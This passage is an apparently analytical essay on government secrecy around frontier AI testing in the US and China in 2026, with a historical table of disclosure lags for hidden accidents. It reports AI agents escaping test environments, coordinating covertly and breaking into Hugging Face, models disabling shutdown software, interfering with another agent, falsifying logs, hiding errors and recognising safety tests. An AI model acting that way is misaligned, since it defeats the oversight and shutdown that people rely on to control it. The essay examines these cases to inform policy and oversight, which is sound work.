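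The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board comes closest to a working model. The president nominates its five members, who are civilian experts, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three can belong to one party. The board inspects the plants that make and maintain American nuclear weapons and publishes its unclassified safety recommendations. The energy secretary must respond to the recommendations but can reject them. In 2018 the Department of Energy issued an order restricting the board's access to some sites and information, and revised it only after Congress had strengthened the board's legal right of access.

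## What the US government kept secret about AI testing in 2026

The United States is not known to have a government-run frontier AI project. But in the summer of 2026, federal agencies began reviewing private companies' most capable models before release and disclosed very little about how they did it. Agencies also reportedly knew about a danger to encryption for months before they warned the public.

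A government can hide its rules for testing models, the results of the tests, or a danger the tests revealed. Hiding a result or a danger withholds a warning, while hiding only the rules makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the government is withholding one. Court papers show that the US government hid its rules. The evidence that it hid test results is much weaker and comes mostly from unnamed sources. The companies themselves have confirmed the danger to encryption, but not how long they and the government kept it private. Nothing made public so far shows a concealed AI accident.

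### The testing framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order that gave agencies 60 days to set up a system for reviewing AI models. The agencies had to design classified tests of hacking ability to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". According to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, the director of the National Security Agency makes that decision after consulting other officials. The agency intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes.

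The agencies also had to write a voluntary framework for developers. It would give the government early access to covered models and let selected "trusted partners" use them before everyone else. The order classified the tests but not the framework.

The government intervened before the framework was ready. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order under export-control powers that it had never before used to restrict access to an AI model. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide within 90 minutes. Some trusted partners later got Mythos 5 back, but the government did not name them or explain how it had chosen them. It lifted the controls on 30 June. This account comes from Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which began a lawsuit against the government. Protect Democracy is a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government.

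On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished but would not describe it, saying that even if things were unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". After officials met technology companies the next day, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models would not need a review. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News. In October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covered, who had been able to read it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

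### Thirty records, all withheld

Protect Democracy requested the framework from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. Two weeks later it narrowed its request to four things:

- the text of the framework
- the identity of the trusted partners
- the legal authority for the system
- the terms on which AI companies take part in GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for reports of software flaws.

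On 30 October the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director replied for all four agencies. It had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld every page. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the office withheld them despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Protect Democracy posted the office's letter and index of records on its website, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes them in detail.

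| Record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. The cyber office wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been wrong, or the government may have classified the document after receiving the request, which its rules allow in some cases. The framework may also refer to the classified tests. But Protect Democracy had said it did not want the tests or thresholds, so the office could have blacked those out. The office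 replied that it could not separate out any part fit to release.

Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects. The office cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to report cyber threats to the government by shielding the companies from liability and keeping their reports confidential. That law would plausibly cover a company's report of a software flaw, but it is less clear why it would cover the government's own rules for testing models.

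Exemption 4 protects confidential business information. The office said it had drawn the trusted partners from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. Naming the partners may also be a security risk, since hackers would learn whose computers to attack to reach an unreleased model. Neither concern would prevent the government from explaining how it chooses partners.

Exemption 5 protects legal advice and internal discussion, including communications with the president. It fits the draft order, which includes a discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, better than it fits the framework. The protection for internal discussion normally covers drafts and advice that officials write before a decision, and the White House had already called the framework complete. Protect Democracy also alleges that officials had shared the framework with selected AI companies,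 which would mean it was no longer purely internal.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims. The draft order was the only record the office offered on the system's legal authority, and the index contained nothing described as GOLD EAGLE's terms. GOLD EAGLE relies on the liability shield in the 2015 Act, which was due to expire on 30 September, so Congress had to decide whether to renew legal protection for a programme whose terms the public had not seen.

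In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) says the government should test frontier models rigorously but objects that nobody outside the government can tell whether it does. A company that the government excludes from early access can't find out why, and voters can't tell whether officials are favouring their friends.

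The group also argues that secrecy makes AI less safe, and contrasts the government with OpenAI. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on how its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face in July. METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups it had invited in, published their own analysis the same day. They used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how roughly 1,200 AI agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and how about 700 of them joined the attack. Other developers could check their own models for the same behaviour, but they could not find out whether the government's review tested for it.

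The government has a reasonable case for keeping the tests themselves secret, because a developer who knew the exact questions could train a model to pass them, and a foreign rival could learn what the NSA looks for. But it could keep the tests secret and still say that it tests whether agents escape and coordinate.

### Test results

The Commerce Department has a centre for testing AI models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In June, officials reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what models can do. In November, unnamed sources told the Associated Press that staff at the centre, which is supposed to be independent, were now reporting informally to a White House office. PBS News carried the story as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

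This could be innocent, since the White House runs the review and needs the results quickly. Reporting to it directly might even keep senior officials better informed. But it would also let political staff see an awkward result before anyone else and decide what happens to it. If the centre has also stopped publishing, the public would depend largely on developers to describe the dangers of their own models.

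The NSA's part in the reviews is even less visible. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published in Axios, VandeHei (2026) wrote that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He named no sources for this and did not identify the models. Some may be publicly known cases, such as the two models that Anthropic suspended in June. Protect Democracy believes that OpenAI privately agreed that month to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted. It is therefore impossible to tell how many of these decisions were secret, or whether an alarming test result prompted any of them.

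The NSA does have a public role, since its director decides which models the June order covers. VandeHei argues that no other federal agency has the skills and staff to test the best models for dangerous abilities, which would be a good reason to use the NSA. But the tests are highly classified, as are many of the agency's tools, so an alarming result would probably be secret automatically.

### The danger to encryption

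Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but would take an attacker far too long to solve. If someone finds a shortcut for one of these problems, every system that uses it becomes weaker at once. Researchers have long expected quantum computers to provide one, so the US standards agency, NIST, has issued "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics. Many organisations have not yet switched to them.

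According to VandeHei, the AI companies and the Trump administration had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's testing centre that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials worried that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it.

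Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, gives some dates for the pauses. One unnamed source said Anthropic had been holding off since October, and two said Google's work had mostly stopped in November.

The government warned the public on 2 December. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reported the NSA's warning that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later. The official notices that day differed on the size of the threat. In passages quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026), the NSA's own notice described a "significant threat" to the cryptography that guards sensitive information. A joint statement by the NSA and two other federal bodies reported no immediate and widespread threat. Both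 could be true, because a weakness that nobody can exploit for several years would not endanger a card payment today but could expose a diplomatic cable that must stay secret for decades.

Three days later the companies confirmed the main facts in a joint statement. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They also said the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithm and said they would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines".

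The companies have confirmed that officials helped to time the disclosure, but the claim that the secret lasted for months is based on VandeHei's reporting. The secret concerned a danger rather than an accident, because the researchers found the weaknesses by looking for them, and nobody is known to have used them in an attack.

### Did a few months of secrecy protect the public?

The argument for temporary secrecy is that a warning also alerts attackers. Once they know a shortcut exists, they have more reason to look for it, and defenders need time to replace the weak encryption.

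Waiting can help if officials use the time to make the switch faster. Suppose, hypothetically, that the switch takes 12 months and that attackers need nine months after a public warning to find the weakness. If the government announces the weakness at once, attackers can exploit it for three months before the switch is complete. If the government waits five months and does nothing, both dates move back by five months and the gap stays the same. If officials spend those five months preparing instructions that shorten the switch to eight months, defenders finish in month 13, one month before the attackers succeed.

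The benefit of delay disappears if a rival finds the weakness on its own. If that happens in month six, an immediate announcement leaves a gap of six months, a well-used delay leaves seven, and a wasted delay leaves 11.

Officials seem to have made some use of the time. The NSA published specific guidance for companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their switch by several years, to the first half of 2027. Unlike many of the accusations about hidden accidents, the warning was widely believed, perhaps because both the government and the companies supported it. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and Google and the software organisation Mozilla sped up their plans.

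But two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third, possibly Chinese, company could too. Encrypted data that an adversary copied during the months of silence will stay exposed even after everyone has switched. A short delay was probably defensible, and withholding the methods is even easier to defend. Outsiders can't properly judge the delay, though, while the companies keep the dates and the affected algorithms secret.

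Press coverage may also have shortened the period of secrecy. The Information reported OpenAI's pause two days before the official warning, and VandeHei writes that the NSA went public sooner than the companies expected.

### Making the secrecy permanent

The NSA is now considering rules that would last much longer. According to the two unnamed sources in the Reuters story, it may require people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography. It may also ask to see any important finding first and limit what commercial users can do with AI models in cryptography. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

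OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has supported the government's right to decide how companies do this research and "who sees what when". But in their joint statement, he and Anthropic's leaders also endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's point that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that industry leaders and independent experts think controls on research would harm national security. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the work instead.

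One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. The other said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

A first look would also give the NSA a conflict of interest. It wants American systems to be secure, but it also breaks other countries' codes, so it could have reason to keep a new weakness secret. It eventually told the public about the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found, but the companies already knew about those, and their staff could have disclosed them if the NSA had stayed silent. Under the proposed rules, many of the people who knew about the next weakness would hold clearances and could go to prison for disclosing it.

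## What Chinese AI developers must report, and what has become public

The NSA's wish to see new cryptographic findings first resembles a duty that China imposed on software companies in 2021. Chinese law now requires AI developers to report a good deal to the government, sometimes within hours, but seldom requires anyone to tell the public. Outsiders still know a fair amount about how Chinese models misbehave, mainly because companies have published the weights of many of them. In autumn 2026, some developers also began to disclose dangers themselves.

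### Reports to the regulators

The broadest duty comes from rules on cybersecurity incidents that took effect on 1 November 2025. Inside Privacy (2025), a law-firm blog, explains that they apply to anyone who builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one. The rules sort incidents by severity. "Relatively major" incidents include a leak of personal data on at least a million people, or direct losses of more than five million yuan (about $700,000). A company that discovers one must send a preliminary report within four hours, a full report within 72 hours, and an analysis within 30 days of resolving the problem.

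Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raised the penalties. Fines for the most serious violations can reach ten million yuan for a company and one million for an individual. A company that reports promptly and honestly may get a lighter penalty or none. This gives companies more reason to report than officials had during SARS, when Beijing held them responsible for the cases themselves. The amendments also add the law's first mention of AI and a commitment to stronger safety oversight, but no details of how the government will provide it.

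These thresholds measure harm that has already happened. An escaped model that stopped a Chinese city's water pumps would probably cause large enough losses to require a report, but one that engineers caught before it did any damage probably wouldn't have to be reported. Under Inside Privacy's interpretation, the rules also cover only incidents inside China, so a Chinese model that did all its damage on foreign servers might fall outside them.

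China's main AI regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, has covered services offered to the public in mainland China since August 2023. A provider that finds its model producing illegal content must stop the output, correct the model and report to the authorities. A service that could sway public opinion also needs a security assessment. The measures exempt models that a company has not offered to the public, so they would not cover an accident like OpenAI's in July 2026, which involved an unreleased model.

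Rules issued in April 2026 apply earlier in a model's development. They require companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they begin, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), from AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI. Some high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. A committee might notice a danger that the incident rules miss, but informing the public is not its job.

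| Rules | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws (2021) | Flaws in its own products | Two days |
| Generative AI (2023) | Illegal content from a public service | Promptly |
| Cybersecurity incidents (2025) | Serious incidents on networks in China | Four hours, with later follow-ups |

All these reports go to the authorities. Under China's privacy law, a company must normally tell people if it has leaked their personal data, which could bring some accidents to light. But that rule would not apply if a model deceived its testers without leaking personal data.

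### Alibaba and the Log4j flaw

In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud discovered a flaw in Log4j, a free program that a huge number of servers used to record what other software did. The flaw let attackers take over those servers. He reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j. Security researchers normally tell a program's maker about a flaw so that it can prepare a fix before attackers learn of the problem.

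On 22 December 2021 Reuters, citing the Chinese newspaper 21st Century Business Herald, reported that the industry ministry had suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud that covered cyber threats. The ministry complained that the company had not promptly reported the flaw to it, and planned to reconsider the suspension after six months.

The rules on software flaws had taken effect that September. They set the two-day deadline and also forbid people to give details of an unpublished flaw to foreigners other than the product's maker. Because Log4j was Apache's product, Alibaba was free to tell Apache, and it is debatable whether the deadline applied to Alibaba at all. The penalty was mild, but other companies could reasonably conclude that they should tell the ministry at least as soon as they tell anyone abroad.

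These rules matter more now that the best AI models find software flaws in large numbers. A government that learns of a flaw early has the same conflict of interest as the NSA, because it can either help fix the flaw or use it to spy.

### Secrets and travel

China revised its Law on Guarding State Secrets in 2024. The law covers secrets about science, technology and the economy as well as defence, so officials could classify information about a frontier model if they thought its release would harm national security or interests. The revision also added a looser category, "work secrets", for information that state bodies and other covered organisations produce or obtain in their duties. Work secrets are not state secrets, but releasing them would have some adverse effect.

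An alarming result at a private company is not automatically a work secret, but once the company reports it, the regulator may have to protect it as one because it obtained the result in the course of its duties. A reporting rule can therefore improve reporting to the government while giving officials a reason to keep the report from the public. The American classification order forbids officials to classify information merely to prevent embarrassment, whereas embarrassment could easily count as an adverse effect under the Chinese law. That law leaves the details to other rules, and it is unclear how far those rules reach into private AI companies.

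In February 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information about China's progress. The next month The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had been unable to travel freely because the company's owner held their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and the first described advice, not a formal ban. Such limits could still make warnings less likely to get out, because travellers can carry news of an accident abroad. Some of the CIA's earliest reports on Kyshtym came from Soviet citizens at a world's fair in Brussels.

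### Thirty-one results from 857 releases

The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. The firm could match published safety results to only 31 specific models, and nine of those had results at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases, or 95 per cent.

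People who downloaded a new Chinese model therefore almost never had the developer's own safety results. But SemiAnalysis acknowledged that the count does not show how many models the companies tested. Chinese law requires some safety assessments to be sent to regulators, and these are not published, so the government may have results for many of the 813 models.

The total also gives every release equal weight. Nine companies could hardly have produced 857 distinct frontier models in under six years, so many of the releases must be small, specialised or slightly updated versions. A company that released a model in ten sizes and published results only for the largest and most dangerous would score 10 per cent, while a company that released one large model and tested it equally well would score 100 per cent. Counting only each company's most capable models would better indicate whether the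 public is missing warnings.

The summary gives no American figure, so we can't tell from the count whether American companies do better. The closest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades companies on their safety practices instead of counting releases. It found that even the strongest performers lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight. American companies have a reputation for publishing more. They also release fewer open models, so a fair comparison would have to define a release the same way for both countries.

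### What outsiders found

Testers don't have to wait for a developer to publish if they can run the model themselves. *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in The Straits Times on 7 August, reported that the American firm Frontier Security had seen Kimi K3, then the newest model from the Beijing company Moonshot, escape from a test environment. The environment came from the British government's AI Security Institute. Unlike some American models that summer, K3 did not try to break into other companies' websites.

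Frontier Security concluded that K3 lacked safeguards against hacking, though an escape can also mean that the test environment was badly built. Neither Moonshot nor the institute had commented when the story appeared. But Moonshot had published K3's weights, so other researchers could check the finding without the company's permission. Unlike the early American claims about Sverdlovsk, this American firm's accusation against a Chinese rival did not have to be taken on trust.

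Some of the most specific findings come from inside China. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Reuters story from October, describes 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash by Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University. The model behaved better than earlier DeepSeek versions in several tests. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software 39 per cent of the time. That fell to 2 per cent when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In another test, it stopped a second AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

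Fangcun said it had received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. It tested the model through DeepSeek's public API rather than running downloaded weights, so its results reflect whatever safeguards DeepSeek applies to the API.

Those safeguards can make a large difference. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, reports that Concordia AI found in late November that a DeepSeek model tried to interfere with its own shutdown in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's filters and 12 per cent with them. Someone who tested only the online service would have seen this behaviour less than a third as often as someone who tested the downloaded weights, which come without the filters.

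Government bodies test Chinese models too, but have been less consistent about naming them. In July 2025 CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now also called Z.ai), and judged two high-risk and nine medium-risk. But most of the test results CAICT has reported are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Users who read a warning about an unnamed model can't tell whether it applies to the one they use. Chinese authorities have since begun building a state-led safety benchmark, according to a July report by Chen (2026), *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. The benchmark will be more useful to the public if they name the models.

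CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, has published an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that measured how often attackers could hijack the model by hiding instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI noted that Z.ai had reported no results of its own on resistance to such attacks.

Models increasingly recognise safety tests, which makes the results of all these tests harder to interpret. The Singapore laboratory Neo Research found that Chinese models had gone in a few months from almost never recognising a safety test to doing so nearly as often as American ones. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60 per cent on its measure, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported a score of nearly 80 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Fangcun also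 warned that DeepSeek's model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, which makes a good result less reassuring, or it may treat the scenario as fiction and behave worse.

### What Chinese developers have disclosed

Chinese researchers have published many papers on dangerous behaviour in AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. Concordia AI's database lists more than 700 technical safety papers by Chinese authors from April 2023 to November 2025. In a more recent study summarised by AI Safety in China, researchers at a Beijing university and the state-owned company China Mobile gave ten frontier models tasks that they could complete only by doing something harmful. Eight misbehaved more than 65 per cent of the time. When shutdown seemed possible, agents sometimes falsified logs and hid their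 errors. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai found that weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones learned to disguise what they were doing.

Even the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology has published work on defending models against users who try to bypass their safeguards, so the subject is not taboo. But these papers mostly describe experiments that the researchers designed, often on several companies' models. They don't show what a developer saw in its own unreleased system.

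DeepSeek now discloses more about its own models than it once did. In September 2025 it published peer-reviewed safety research on its R1 and V3 models in *Nature*. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) called DeepSeek the first major AI company to do so. The research found that open models were particularly vulnerable to malicious attacks. It appeared about eight months after R1's release, when people around the world had already downloaded the model.

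Moonshot made its disclosure about its next model at the launch. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), the company removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot was admitting that its precaution had removed only a small part of the increase. The company also had a commercial reason to publish the figures, because they showed how capable the new model was.

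The most alarming disclosure came from MiniMax, a Shanghai company that launched its M4 model at the beginning of December 2026. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), published in the party newspaper Global Times, reports MiniMax's account of training and testing the model. The company said M4 had broken modern cryptographic schemes that had passed peer review and had no publicly known breaks, and had found many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used kinds of software. It said M4 had also shown that it could escape from a test environment and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure, which led the company to strengthen its defences.

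Nobody outside MiniMax could have detected an attack on its internal systems, so the company could easily have kept it secret. MiniMax disclosed it anyway, and a party newspaper repeated the disclosure to foreign readers. The article presented the disclosure as a sign that Chinese companies are responsible, which may help explain why it could be published. The article did not name the cryptographic schemes, and many peer-reviewed schemes protect nothing important. Still, the finding makes it less likely that Anthropic and OpenAI could have kept such abilities out of China for long by staying silent.

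DeepSeek published its risk policy on 3 December. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) explains that the company will compare each new model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

1. A model weaker than the best open model is in the lowest tier, L1. DeepSeek may publish its weights after an ordinary safety assessment.
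2. A model that matches the best open model, but not the best closed ones, is L2. It needs further analysis, measures to reduce the risks, and approval from an ethics committee of at least seven people.
3. A model that matches the best closed models is L3. DeepSeek will publish its weights only if an assessment finds a sufficient margin of safety.

DeepSeek will also test models without its server-side filters before releasing their weights, which should catch the difference that Concordia AI found.

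The tiers are relative to the best existing models, so they can loosen over time. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed one scores 80. A new model that scores 70 is L2. If a competitor then publishes an open model that scores 75, the new model becomes L1, although it is no less dangerous. DeepSeek could reply that withholding it would no longer protect anyone, since attackers could use the competitor's model.

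Under the policy, each release will come with a statement of the risks DeepSeek evaluated and its reasons for publishing, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*. But DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full safety analyses for the most capable models. If it decides that a model is too dangerous to release, no statement will be due, so the public might learn the least about the models the company considers most dangerous. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策*, an article for the business newspaper Yicai, Liu (2026) also doubted whether companies would keep such voluntary promises when they conflicted with commercial interests.

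### Immature companies or political constraint?

Chinese AI companies may have published few results because they are young, busy and have little reason to publish. They have released models quickly to catch up with American rivals. Sarah Sun, who runs a Singapore non-profit called AI Governance Exchange, told reporters that American companies regularly publish risk assessments partly to help them raise money. Chinese companies may not have had the same incentive. If so, they should disclose more as their models become more capable and foreign customers ask harder questions.

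The other explanation is political. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for the most serious risks without publishing the details. Experts told the newspaper that Beijing's vigilance about AI made companies keep quiet to avoid damaging market confidence. In Wuhan, national officials let laboratories study a dangerous virus but forbade them to publish without permission. A similar unwritten rule for AI would be hard for outsiders to detect.

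The disclosures of late 2026 support the commercial explanation. Several Chinese companies began to describe their models' dangers that autumn, when the models had come close to the frontier but the country had not become freer. State pressure can even lead to disclosure. According to Chow's *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training*, Beijing was tightening its oversight of the industry when DeepSeek published information about its training data and its models' risks.

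The political explanation fits better with what Chinese companies have not disclosed. Almost everything they have disclosed about dangerous behaviour concerns tests and experiments. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all admitted that their models had got into real outside systems. The nearest Chinese equivalent is MiniMax's account of attacks on its own infrastructure, which involved no outside victim. But Chinese models may have caused fewer accidents of this kind, or their developers may have failed to notice them, as OpenAI did at first. A Chinese victim might also be more reluctant than Hugging Face was to publish what it had seen.

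Both explanations are probably partly right. Companies can use test results as advertising, so commercial pressure seems enough to explain why a company publishes few of them for a small model. It would be a weaker explanation if a Chinese model shut down a hospital in China and the company said nothing, because an accident with victims embarrasses officials as well as the company. The first serious accident of that kind would provide better evidence about political constraint than many more safety reports.

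### If the weights stop

Outsiders can currently test more of China's large models than America's. *China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison of the two countries by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, counts fifteen Chinese organisations and four American ones that have published an original model with at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025. Open weights are therefore an unusually important source of information about Chinese AI, but companies are becoming more careful with them. *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (Mo, 2026) reported that MiniMax planned to publish M4's weights some weeks after launch. In July, *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts had warned the government might soon change its approach to open weights.

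Developers have good reason to be cautious about publishing a model's weights. They can add a filter to an online service or block a malicious customer, but they can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. If M4 can do what MiniMax says, publishing it unchanged could help criminals everywhere.

Outsiders could still test models through online services, as Fangcun did. But the company could watch the tests, change the model halfway through or refuse to serve a critic. Researchers could not reliably repeat an old experiment, because the company might have replaced the version they used. They also could not test the model without the company's filters.

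A partial release could mislead people too. MiniMax has restricted some of M4's abilities in the public version, which may be much safer than the model that attacked the company's systems. If outsiders later test the public weights and find little danger, their results may not apply to the unrestricted model. MiniMax will offer the restricted abilities only to a small number of approved research institutions in China. Those institutions may be the only outsiders able to check the company's most alarming claims, and Chinese secrecy law would apply to whatever they found.

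## Where the accident record fits AI and where it does not

If Chinese companies stop publishing weights and American projects become classified, outsiders will have to rely on the kinds of evidence that exposed earlier accidents. That evidence usually showed that something had happened, but was much worse at showing why.

The table gives separate lags for the event and for its cause or scale. For diseases, both lags run from when doctors or a laboratory first noticed something wrong.

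| Case | Site | Outside trace | First public account | Lag for the event | Lag for the cause or scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym, 1957 | Military | Fallout, recorded in ecology papers | An exiled biologist | 19 years | 19 years abroad, 32 at home |
| Windscale fire, 1957 | Military | Contaminated milk | The authorities | Days | Weeks in summary, 30 years in full |
| Goldsboro, 1961 | Military | Wreckage | The press | About a day | 52 years for an expert's memo on the near-detonation |
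| Leningrad reactor, 1975 | Civilian | None known abroad | Unclear | Unclear | About 16 years |
| Birmingham smallpox, 1978 | Civilian | A patient | Health authorities | Six days | Six days for the source; route still unknown |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Military | Patients and dead livestock | Local officials, who blamed meat | Days locally, months abroad | 13 years |
| Damascus, 1980 | Military | An explosion near reporters | The press | Minutes | Three days for the warhead |
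| Chernobyl, 1986 | Civilian | Fallout over Sweden | Swedish monitors | Two days | About 18 months for the control rods |
| SARS, 2002–03 | Civilian | Patients | Text messages | About two months | About four months |
| Beijing SARS leak, 2004 | Civilian | Patients | The government | 18 days | Weeks; exact route unconfirmed |
| Ruthenium cloud, 2017 | Civilian work at a state plant | Ruthenium in the air | An Italian laboratory | Days | Russia has admitted nothing |
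| Nyonoksa, 2019 | Military | Blast signals and isotopes | Russian officials | Days | Weeks for the nuclear reaction; device unconfirmed |
| Lanzhou, 2019 | Civilian | Patients | Local officials | Four weeks | About ten months |
| Wuhan, 2019–20 | Civilian | Patients and travellers | A leaked hospital notice | About a week | About four weeks for human spread; origin unknown |

In at least 11 of the 14 cases, some of the public knew within a month that something had happened. The cause usually took longer to become public. In four of the six military cases, the public waited more than a decade for the cause or for an important part of the official findings. Leningrad is the only civilian case with a known lag that long, although Russia still hasn't admitted where the ruthenium came from.

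Fallout, patients and wreckage revealed most of the accidents, but the causes more often emerged from official papers or insiders. These are famous cases, not a random sample, so it would be a mistake to apply their average delay before disclosure to AI.

### Accidents that are still hidden

The average would be misleading even if the table included every accident that has ever become public. Suppose governments hid 100 accidents 40 years ago, and hidden accidents become public at a constant rate of 0.02 a year, or roughly a 2 per cent chance each year. An accident then stays hidden for an average of 50 years (1 ÷ 0.02). After 40 years, about 45 per cent of the accidents are still hidden (e^(−0.02 × 40)), so historians know of about 55.

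Those 55 stayed hidden for an average of only 17.4 years (50 − 40 × 0.449 ÷ 0.551). None of them can have been hidden for more than 40 years, because accidents with longer delays have not been found yet.

The bias is stronger for recent accidents. If the governments had hidden the 100 accidents only five years ago, outsiders would know of about ten, with an average delay of two and a half years. Governments would seem to have become much quicker to admit accidents between the two groups, even though the rate of disclosure had not changed. The lags in the table are mostly shorter for recent cases, and this bias could explain part of the difference.

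A few more cases would not solve the problem. If the true average delay were 100 years instead of 50, the known accidents from 40 years ago would have an average delay of nearly 19 years instead of 17, and a dozen cases are too few to detect that difference.

The real rate also varies. It rises when a regime falls or an archive opens, and it may be close to zero for an accident that had few witnesses and left no outside trace, which could be true of many AI accidents.

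### What an AI accident leaves behind

A model that deceives its testers inside a data centre causes no fallout or injuries that outsiders could detect, and the evidence may exist only in the developer's logs. Even the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents followed earlier events that outsiders could not see. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents had been communicating in May through Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. OpenAI published this in August, after the break-in.

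Once a model breaks into someone else's systems, the victim has evidence too. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events, but could not tell whose model had attacked it, or whether that model was hosted or had open weights. Radioactive fallout is easier to trace, because investigators can use its composition and the wind to find the source. But an AI agent can choose a misleading route for its traffic. OpenAI found that its models had relayed some of their traffic through an account on an unrelated service.

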